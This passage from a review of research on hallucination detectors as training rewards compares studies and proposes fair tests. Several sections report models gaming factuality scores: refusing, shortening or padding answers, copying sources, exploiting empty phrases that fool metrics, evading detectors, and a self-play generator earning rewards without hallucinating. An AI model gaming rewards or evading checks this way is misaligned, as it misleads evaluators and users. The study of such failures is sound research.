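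The headline result is a 58% fall in hallucinations, of which only 10 points come from changes in what the policy writes unaided. The next table compares this with the untrained model under the same monitoring. The rows other than the last are calculated from the paper's published counts, and all figures are percentages of the original model's hallucinations:

| System | Fewer errors in unaided writing | Fewer errors after repairs appear in the text | Errors resolved by repairs, net | Total fall |
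|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with monitoring | 0 | 26 | 5 | 31 |
| Trained policy, one repair sampled | 10 | 35 | 12 | 57 |
| Trained policy, best of 32 repairs | 10 | 35 | 13 | 58 |

The second column has the largest value in every row. After the system inserts a repair into an answer, the model has the repair in its context and writes the rest of the answer more carefully. The untrained model does this too, so more than half of the total improvement needs no training. Training adds about 26 points when the system samples one repair for both the trained and untrained models.

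The original model wrote about 17.5 hallucinations per answer, and the trained policy wrote 15.8 unaided. The number of claims barely changed (63.6 and 63.4), so the policy didn't improve by saying less. The gain is modest but interesting, because the training rewarded only repairs, not the original answers. Scores on standard benchmarks stayed within about a point, except on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, where the score fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

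Errors counted as "resolved" are still in the text, followed by a correction or an admission that the claim was unreliable. The trained policy also learned to change almost every claim the probe flagged, including the true ones, whereas the untrained model had left 29% to 44% of wrongly flagged claims alone. This happened because defending a claim always earned zero reward. The harm affects roughly one true claim per answer and is subtracted in the net figures. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken repair disrupted the rest of the text. In one, the policy wrote that it knew nothing about the legal case it was describing, then kept retracting its claims about the case.

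Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the data for the probes and judged the final answers, using the same prompts, so the policy may have scored higher by learning Gemini's mistakes. Prasad and colleagues manually audited the labels, which reduces this concern.

### A weaker judge as the reward

An earlier version of RLFR comes closer to testing whether detector quality matters. Instead of using the repair probes, Prasad and colleagues asked Gemma to rate the repairs and trained on those ratings. The policy hallucinated more, which they attribute to Gemma being poor at telling good repairs from bad ones.

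Other results support this explanation. When used to choose among 256 repairs by the untrained model, the probes resolved about 34% of the caught hallucinations and Gemma's ratings about 22%, so the scorer that was better at selection was also the better reward. But the two training runs used different versions of the method, and Prasad and colleagues judged the failed one too expensive to repeat. The comparison suggests that a sufficiently poor detector can do harm, but it doesn't show that every improvement to a reasonably good detector makes the policy more factual.

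Cost also affects the choice of detector. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards with probes for the first 300 steps, and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. Even if Gemini were more accurate, a developer with a fixed budget could train on far more examples with the probes.

### When the reward is also the judge

In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train a detector from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and use it in the rewards for faithfulness and writing quality. A response with no flagged passages gets 1 point for faithfulness, and any other response loses points in proportion to the share of its text that the detector flags. The reward for writing quality applies only if the detector flags nothing.

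On RAGTruth, the detector has an F1 score of 78.1%, compared with 74.6% for the model it started from and 66.4% for a version trained only to imitate labels. When the detector provided the reward, the share of hallucinated answers on MultiHopRAG, a set of questions about retrieved documents, fell from 3.29% to 1.02%. Creative writing scores rose from 17.0% to 27.5%.

The hallucination figures come from the detector itself. On the question-answering part of RAGTruth, the detector misses 35% of the responses that contain a hallucination, so the measured rate would also fall if the policy had only learned to produce the kinds of hallucination the detector misses. Yu and colleagues ran each experiment once, and their main baselines vary how the rewards are combined, not which detector supplies them.

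*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses different factuality checks for training and evaluation. Its reward combines a checklist of facts with a model that estimates truthfulness, so training requires no searches. The final evaluation checks claims against retrieved evidence, so a policy that had only learned to satisfy the reward would be less likely to score well.

### Whether published gains hold up

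Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five methods that use different signals to train models for factuality. FLAME and FactAlign check the claims in long answers before training begins, while FactGRPO checks them during training. KnowRL and FAITH mostly reward correct short answers and suitable refusals.

None of the five reproduced in full. FLAME came close on factuality, with a biography FActScore of 54.2 compared with the published 47.9. But its answers won only 37.7% of comparisons on general helpfulness, compared with the published 51.2%, so the claim that it improved factuality without reducing helpfulness did not hold. FactAlign's released model scored 2.7 points above its starting model, but the version that Amatya and colleagues trained themselves scored 2.6 points below its own baseline.

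They then applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting models on two sets of short questions and two sets of requests for long answers. The only significant improvements over the original model were two results on long answers. FAITH lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by about 25 points, and FactGRPO lowered it by about 18.

Amatya and colleagues conclude that the design of the reward matters more than the training algorithm. Methods that trained on the policy's latest outputs did about as well as those that used a fixed set of responses. Fresh outputs alone didn't solve the problem, which is some evidence that an outdated detector doesn't explain all the failures.

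The five methods differ in their detectors, training data and reward formulas, so the study can't isolate the effect of detector accuracy. It also used small add-on sets of weights instead of retraining whole models, and gave FactGRPO a tenth of its published training. Some of the original gains may appear only with more training. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat a gain in one paper's set-up as evidence that its detector would be a good reward elsewhere.

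### A detector proposed as a reward

*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) suggests a more precise training signal. Its detector, TokenHD, scores each token in a mathematical solution for errors. A reward based on these scores could discourage a faulty step without discouraging the sound reasoning around it. The largest version of TokenHD has an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.90 on four mathematical benchmarks.

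The paper describes the detector as providing "dense reward supervision", but an appendix says only that it could. The two applications the paper tests, choosing among ten solutions and guiding revisions, leave the generator's weights unchanged. In the revision test, GPT-4o-mini corrected 19.9% of its wrong solutions when suspected errors were highlighted, compared with 16.9% when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

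The first application illustrates why success at selection may not carry over to training. The best rule scored each solution by the lowest estimated chance of error among its tokens, then picked the solution with the lowest score. This gave a right answer 35.2% of the time, compared with 31.8% when solutions were scored by the average over all tokens. The same rule would be easy to exploit as a reward, because a policy could add one token with an extremely low estimated chance of error to every solution without improving its reasoning.

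TokenHD comes in four sizes, so a researcher could train one policy with each and see whether the more accurate detectors produce policies that are better at math. But the detectors may be too similar in accuracy to give a clear answer. On Math-500, a standard set of math problems, the F1 score for locating errors is 63.6 for the smallest version and 64.6 for the largest. Ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide the effect of a one-point difference.

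## How factuality scores rise without better text, and what a fair test needs

A model can raise its factuality score without serving the reader better. It can make fewer claims, make vaguer ones, add true statements that nobody asked for, copy its source or refuse to answer. Researchers have seen several of these behaviors in models trained on factuality scores. A fair comparison of detectors therefore has to measure omissions as well as errors in the text.

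### When precision rises and true claims fall

Suppose a model answers a question about a historical figure with 40 claims, 28 of them true. Its factual precision is 70%. After training, it answers the same question with 10 claims, 9 of them true. Precision has risen to 90%, but the reader gets 9 true claims instead of 28.

Measuring this loss directly would take a list of everything a good answer should contain, and most open questions have no such list. Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, proposed choosing a number, $K$, of true claims that would be enough. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adopted the resulting score, F1@K. If an answer has $S$ supported claims and $N$ unsupported ones, then

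$$P = \frac{S}{S+N} \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

An answer with no supported claims scores zero. With $K$ set to 20, the long answer has full recall and an F1@K of 0.82, while the short one has a recall of 0.45 and an F1@K of 0.60. The long answer, which has more true claims, now scores higher, but with any $K$ up to 11 the short answer does.

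$K$ is easy to set when the task supplies the content. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025), one task is to write a text that includes every claim in the input, so $K$ is the number of those claims. For open questions, Song and colleagues use the median number of claims in all the tested models' answers to that type of request. Adding several models that make many claims can therefore raise $K$ and change which of the other models scores highest. The median also includes false claims, and it sets the same target for a famous scientist and an obscure one. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* calls the constant "semi-arbitrary" and reports the number of supported claims instead.

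F1@K also rewards guessing. While $S$ is below $K$, the formula simplifies to $2S/(S+N+K)$, and adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being true is more than half the current score. For the short answer above, a guess with a 31% chance of being true would raise the expected score. Kalai and colleagues argue that similar grading teaches models to guess.

The table shows how the two scores typically respond to each change:

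| Change to the text | Factual precision | F1@K | A measure that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer claims | Rises if the doubtful ones go | Falls if too few true claims remain | Supported claims per request |
| Vaguer claims | Rises | Rises | Coverage of specific facts |
| Irrelevant true claims | Rises | Rises | Coverage, or readers' preferences |
| Copying the source | Rises | Rises | Overlap with the source |
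| Refusing | Rises if refusals don't count | Zero for each refusal | Answer rate |

"She was born in England in the 1960s" is more likely to be true than "She was born in Leeds on 3 March 1962", but neither score gives extra credit for the detail. Scores also depend on how a checker splits sentences into claims. Song and colleagues found that SAFE, Wei and colleagues' checker, extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number" and divided a statement about one museum into four overlapping claims. Their own checker, VeriScore, extracts only claims specific enough to verify, and human raters preferred its lists to SAFE's 93% of the time. This filter reduces the credit for trivia, but a vague claim that passes it still counts as much as an exact one.

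*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) replaces $K$ with a list of facts. Its system retrieves documents about the request, extracts facts from them and removes duplicates. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the request and importance to the topic, and the system can give higher-rated facts more weight. An answer then gets no recall for irrelevant claims, or for giving only the decade when the list has an exact date.

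On LongFact, a set of requests for long answers on many topics, longer answers covered only slightly more of the listed facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per answer and covered 44.4% of the facts (unweighted), while GPT-4o mini made about 38 claims and covered 42.6%. However, the lists average only between 7 and 11 facts per request, and they can only include what the retrieved documents contain.

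### Shorter answers and more refusals after training

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, with a reward that gave a long answer a point only if a judge found every claim supported. Such a reward favours short answers even if the model learns nothing new about what is true, because every extra claim adds a chance of error.

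Both models' answers became much shorter. The next table shows results before and after training. The last column is calculated from the two before it. The questions in FACTS Grounding are about a supplied document.

| Model and task | Answers with no errors | Claims per answer | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo, FACTS Grounding | 35.0% → 79.4% | 14.2 → 5.4 | 85.2% → 94.0% | 12.1 → 5.1 |
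| Qwen, FACTS Grounding | 47.1% → 79.4% | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| MiMo, LongFact | 32.0% → 51.5% | 23.3 → 15.9 | 84.7% → 91.2% | 19.7 → 14.5 |
| Qwen, LongFact | 38.0% → 73.0% | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 |
| MiMo, biographies | 1.0% → 10.0% | 19.7 → 11.3 | 19.1% → 27.2% | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| Qwen, biographies | 5.0% → 44.2% | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 |

Precision rose in all six rows, but the number of supported claims fell in five. The exception was Qwen's biographies, which had half as many claims in total but more supported ones. Shortening isn't inevitable, since RLFR, Prasad and colleagues' probe-based method, left the number of claims almost unchanged.

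Some of the improvement came from refusals. The study counts a long answer with no claims as correct, and the trained Qwen models refused about 30% of the biography requests. If those refusals contained no claims, they account for about 30 of the 44 points in the table. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, mostly because it had learned to decline, and its right answers also fell, from 2.7% to 1.8%.

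Declining can be the best response to a question the model can't answer, but common scores treat refusals in incompatible ways. FActScore leaves them out of its average, Wang and colleagues count them as correct, and F1@K gives them zero, the same score as an answer in which every claim is false.

Wang and colleagues' reward included a small penalty for uninformative answers. They also tried two alternatives. The first rewarded the model when a judge rated its answer more informative than the original model's. This didn't meaningfully increase the number of claims, perhaps because the judge marked down the original's longer answers for their errors. The second rewarded the model for making as many claims as the original. Answers became longer, but they were less accurate on all three benchmarks than with either the small penalty or the judge-based reward.

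### Paying for relevance

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports that rewarding factual precision alone led to shorter, less detailed answers, and that rewarding both precision and detail led to irrelevant ones. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment said he was an immigration lawyer and then gave many correct facts about immigration law, an answer that F1@K would reward.

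The paper's combined reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,W$$

where $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the total number. $W$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different weights and averaged the results over six sets of requests for long answers. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred an answer to the original model's:

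| Reward | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

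The model trained with the reward for precision and detail had the highest precision and the second-highest number of supported claims, but GPT-4o rated its answers lowest. The researchers found that the model had added general statements that were true but less relevant. A developer who looked only at the two factual measures might well have chosen this model.

The precision-only run in this table doesn't show the shortening that the paper describes elsewhere. Total claims fell from about 46 to 40, but supported claims rose. This may be because the precision term divides by $T+1$, which already rewards longer answers. A single true claim scores only 0.5, while 50 true claims score 0.98.

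The paper's main model, trained for precision and preference without the detail term, gained 23.1 points of precision and made 23% more supported claims. A version trained on a fixed set of compared answers reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time.

Training used a faster version of VeriScore, while the final evaluation used the original with different underlying models. The preference judge also changed, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o. These changes make it less likely that the model had only learned one judge's quirks. But both versions of VeriScore follow the same steps, and the study has no human evaluation.

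### Rubrics for completeness

After seeing answers shorten in 2025, several of the same researchers tried to specify what an answer should contain. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give each question a rubric of required and optional points. Two language models draft rubrics separately, and a third merges them. An answer earns up to 0.8 in proportion to how many required points it covers. If it covers them all, it can earn the other 0.2 from optional points.

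They trained Qwen3-4B and a version of Llama-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with five rewards. "Support" in the table is all-or-nothing, so one unsupported sentence reduces it to zero. The first three results columns show Qwen's scores on FACTS Grounding, averaged over two judges. The last shows how often Qwen beat a fixed baseline model in creative-writing comparisons.

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences | Creative-writing wins |
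|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44% | 60% | 9.5 | 20.8% |
| Support | 81% | 43% | 4.6 | 10.8% |
| Support, detail and preference | 71% | 55% | 8.9 | 20.6% |
| Support and rubric | 61% | 72% | 13.8 | 18.0% |
| Support, rubric and preference | 58% | 75% | 15.4 | 29.2% |
| Rubric | 25% | 85% | 28.4 | 37.6% |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but it also made answers half as long and less complete. Combining support, rubric and preference rewards improved on the original model on every measure. On the Llama model, each of the two rewards without a rubric raised the share of fully supported answers from 21% to about 50%, averaged over four benchmarks, but cut the number of factual sentences by more than half.

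The rubric-only result looks worse than it probably is, because all-or-nothing scoring gives complete answers lower scores and short ones higher scores. If errors were independent, a model that wrote 28 factual sentences and got them all right 25% of the time would have support for about 95% of its sentences. The same calculation gives about 92% for the original model and 96% for the support-only version. These figures are rough because errors tend to cluster, but Wang and colleagues also found that the share of supported claims changed much less during training than the other measures.

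The paper's averages may also overstate the damage from the support-only reward. Across the four benchmarks, Qwen's coverage fell from 0.459 to 0.334. About 70% of that drop comes from biographies written without a source, where the original model's coverage was 0.39 and every trained version's was below 0.05. Those versions include the rubric-only one, so rewarding support can't be the whole explanation.

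Training and evaluation used the same judge prompt to score rubric coverage and the same process to write the rubrics. The gains in coverage therefore need to be confirmed with independently written checklists. CL-bench, an outside test with its own checklists, provides some evidence for them. Qwen solved 12.6% of its tasks before training, 9.0% after training with a reward for support alone, and 13.6% after training with the three-part reward.

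### Copying and empty phrases

A summary made of sentences copied from its source will seldom contradict that source, but it may be a poor summary. Ladhak and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, asked whether methods that seemed to improve faithfulness had simply made summarisers copy more. A standard summariser and a method designed to improve faithfulness were each less faithful than a control that copied the same amount.

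Copying can also hide an error from a metric. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six automatic metrics on summaries with known mistakes. When they appended random sentences from the source and left the mistakes in place, four of the metrics gave much higher scores. The scores often rose at least as much as when they corrected the mistakes.

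Adding phrases with no content also raised scores. Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs that were common in high-scoring summaries and chose "the document discusses". Appending this phrase, or a sentence claiming that the summary agreed with the document, raised the scores of the same four metrics by about 0.10 to 0.15. This increase was often larger than the score difference between summaries by large and small models. In a hand-picked example, one metric's score for a claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49.

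Few summarisers would write such phrases on their own, so we can infer little from the result about how the metrics rank ordinary summaries. It matters more for training, because reinforcement learning is also a search for whatever raises the score. All six metrics also did worse on summaries that a simple classifier misjudged from their surface features, so they may rely on some of the same shortcuts that inflate scores on detection benchmarks.

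GPT-4o mini, prompted to act as a judge, was the most robust of the six and was barely affected by the empty phrases. But it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. When the source contradicted well-known facts, it preferred an unsupported summary to a supported one about 3% of the time, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate. A faithfulness test that uses such a judge needs to check it on sources that are fictional, outdated or wrong.

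### When the detector is also the judge

An evaluation is circular when the detector used to select text or train the generator also scores the result. Suppose ten candidate answers are equally factual, and the detector's score for each is its true factuality plus a random error. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value. Selecting the top-scoring answer would therefore raise the measured factuality without making the text more factual.

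When the text has not improved, a judge whose errors are unrelated to the detector's would show no gain. If the judge's errors had the same spread as the detector's and a correlation of 0.5 with them, it would still show half of the detector's false gain. Using a different model as the judge is therefore not enough if it shares the detector's training data or search results, or tends to miss the same errors.

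Using the same model as both reward and judge weakens one of the few direct comparisons between rewards. In preliminary experiments, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that Gemini Flash worked less well as a reward than GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. But GPT-OSS-120B was also the final judge on FACTS Grounding, which gives any policy trained on its verdicts an advantage there. For biographies and LongFact, they used Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search as the judge, which is a more independent test. RLFR is also weakened by overlap between training and grading, since Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers.

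Changing the judge makes absolute scores hard to compare. On requests for the same 183 biographies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has a factual precision of 25.9% in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* and 8.0% in the study by Jafari and colleagues. The first searches Google for each claim, while the second checks claims against Wikipedia passages retrieved for the request and counts any claim those passages don't mention as unsupported. The prompts may have differed too. Every system in a comparison should therefore be scored by the same judge using the same evidence.

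### When training changes the text

Detector drift is a loss of accuracy that occurs because training makes the model's text less like the text the detector learned on. For example, suppose a model's answers contain 80 invented dates, of which the detector catches 90%, and 20 false causes, of which it catches 20%. The detector flags 76 of these 100 false claims. Training then removes nine-tenths of the invented dates and none of the false causes, leaving 28 false claims. The detector catches only about 11 of them, so its recall has fallen from 76% to 40% although the detector has not changed.

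In this example, training cut false claims by 72%. By the detector's count, the cut was 85%, and the detector can provide little further training signal about false causes. Its count can also become less accurate if the policy learns to write the same falsehood in a form the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that training with lie detectors can produce either honesty or evasion, depending on the conditions.

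An obvious response is to retrain the detector as the text changes. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a generator that learns to write hallucinations on purpose. The generator receives a higher reward when the detector usually misses a hallucination, but none if the detector never catches it, since the detector would learn little from an impossible example. The detector then trains on the new hallucinations and faithful answers, and the cycle repeats.

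To test whether the changing generator mattered, they compared it with a fixed one, using the same amount of detector training. The scores are averages over 11 faithfulness tests, using F1 averaged over the two labels:

| Generator | Before self-play | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes each round | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Fixed | 82.5 | 83.3 | 73.6 |

A second round of training on the fixed generator's examples made the detector much worse than it had been at the start. More training can therefore harm a detector if its examples stay the same. But the gain from the changing generator was small, and the comparison covers only one detector model and two rounds.

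Without safeguards, the generator also learned to earn rewards by writing faithful answers, which the detector correctly left unflagged and the system wrongly counted as successful hallucinations. All 500 test outputs earned a reward, but none of the ten that Yang and colleagues checked by hand was a hallucination. They added a check that each output omitted the correct answer or introduced an unsupported name. The generator then produced evasive replies, so they added a penalty for those. With both safeguards, nine of ten checked outputs were hallucinations.

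This method makes labeling easy because the system prompts the generator to produce errors. A policy trained to be factual makes errors without being prompted to, so someone has to check its new outputs against outside evidence before using them to train the detector. Yang and colleagues don't test whether their improved detector would make another model's text more factual.

### A fair test of several detectors

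A test of best-of-n could begin with a fixed pool of answers. Four models might each write eight answers to the same 300 requests, giving 9,600 answers. An independent judge would check every claim once. Each detector would then choose one of each model's eight answers to each request, so that all the detectors had the same generators, prompts and sampling budget. Testing another detector would not require generating or judging any new answers.

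A fair test should use many detectors, ranging from near guessing to the best available. If the true correlation between benchmark score and improvement in the text is 0.6, a study needs about 20 detectors to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from zero. For a correlation of 0.5, it needs about 30. Twenty versions of one probe would provide less evidence than 20 detectors of different kinds, because versions of one probe tend to make the same mistakes. Adding random noise to a good detector's scores is an easy way to create weaker detectors, but real detectors also have systematic biases, so noisy copies should only supplement them.

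Each detector needs at least two scores: its AUROC on a public benchmark and its accuracy in ranking answers to the same request within the pool. If only the second predicts better text, the problem is the benchmark, not detection itself. The researchers should calculate the correlations separately for each of the four generators, since a detector that works well for one may not work well for another.

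Comparing the detector with three simple selectors would help readers interpret the results. One picks at random, one always picks the shortest answer, and an oracle shows how much improvement the pool allows. A detector that raises precision no more than the shortest-answer rule may be doing little more than favouring short answers.

The judge should use different models and evidence than the detectors use. Before the test, the researchers can add copied sentences and empty phrases to some answers and confirm that the judge still finds the original errors. People with access to sources should then check a random sample of answers without knowing which detector chose each one. At the $4 per biography that Min and colleagues paid in 2023, checking 500 answers would cost about $2,000.

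For each detector, the results should include factual precision, claims per answer, supported claims per request (counting refusals as zero), coverage of a rubric that no detector developer wrote, the answer rate and, for summaries, the amount of copying. If the detectors delete claims or abstain, comparing them at a single threshold each could favour the most cautious one. It's better to compare precision at the same answer rate and similar coverage, or to plot how precision trades off against both.

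The test would have to be smaller for detectors used in training, because each detector requires new training runs. It could compare five or six detectors of clearly different accuracy, with three runs per detector and the same number of updates in each run. That would show whether differences between detectors exceed the ordinary variation between runs, but it would not give a precise correlation. The independent judge would label text from several points in each run to track both the policy's progress and the detector's accuracy on the policy's latest text.
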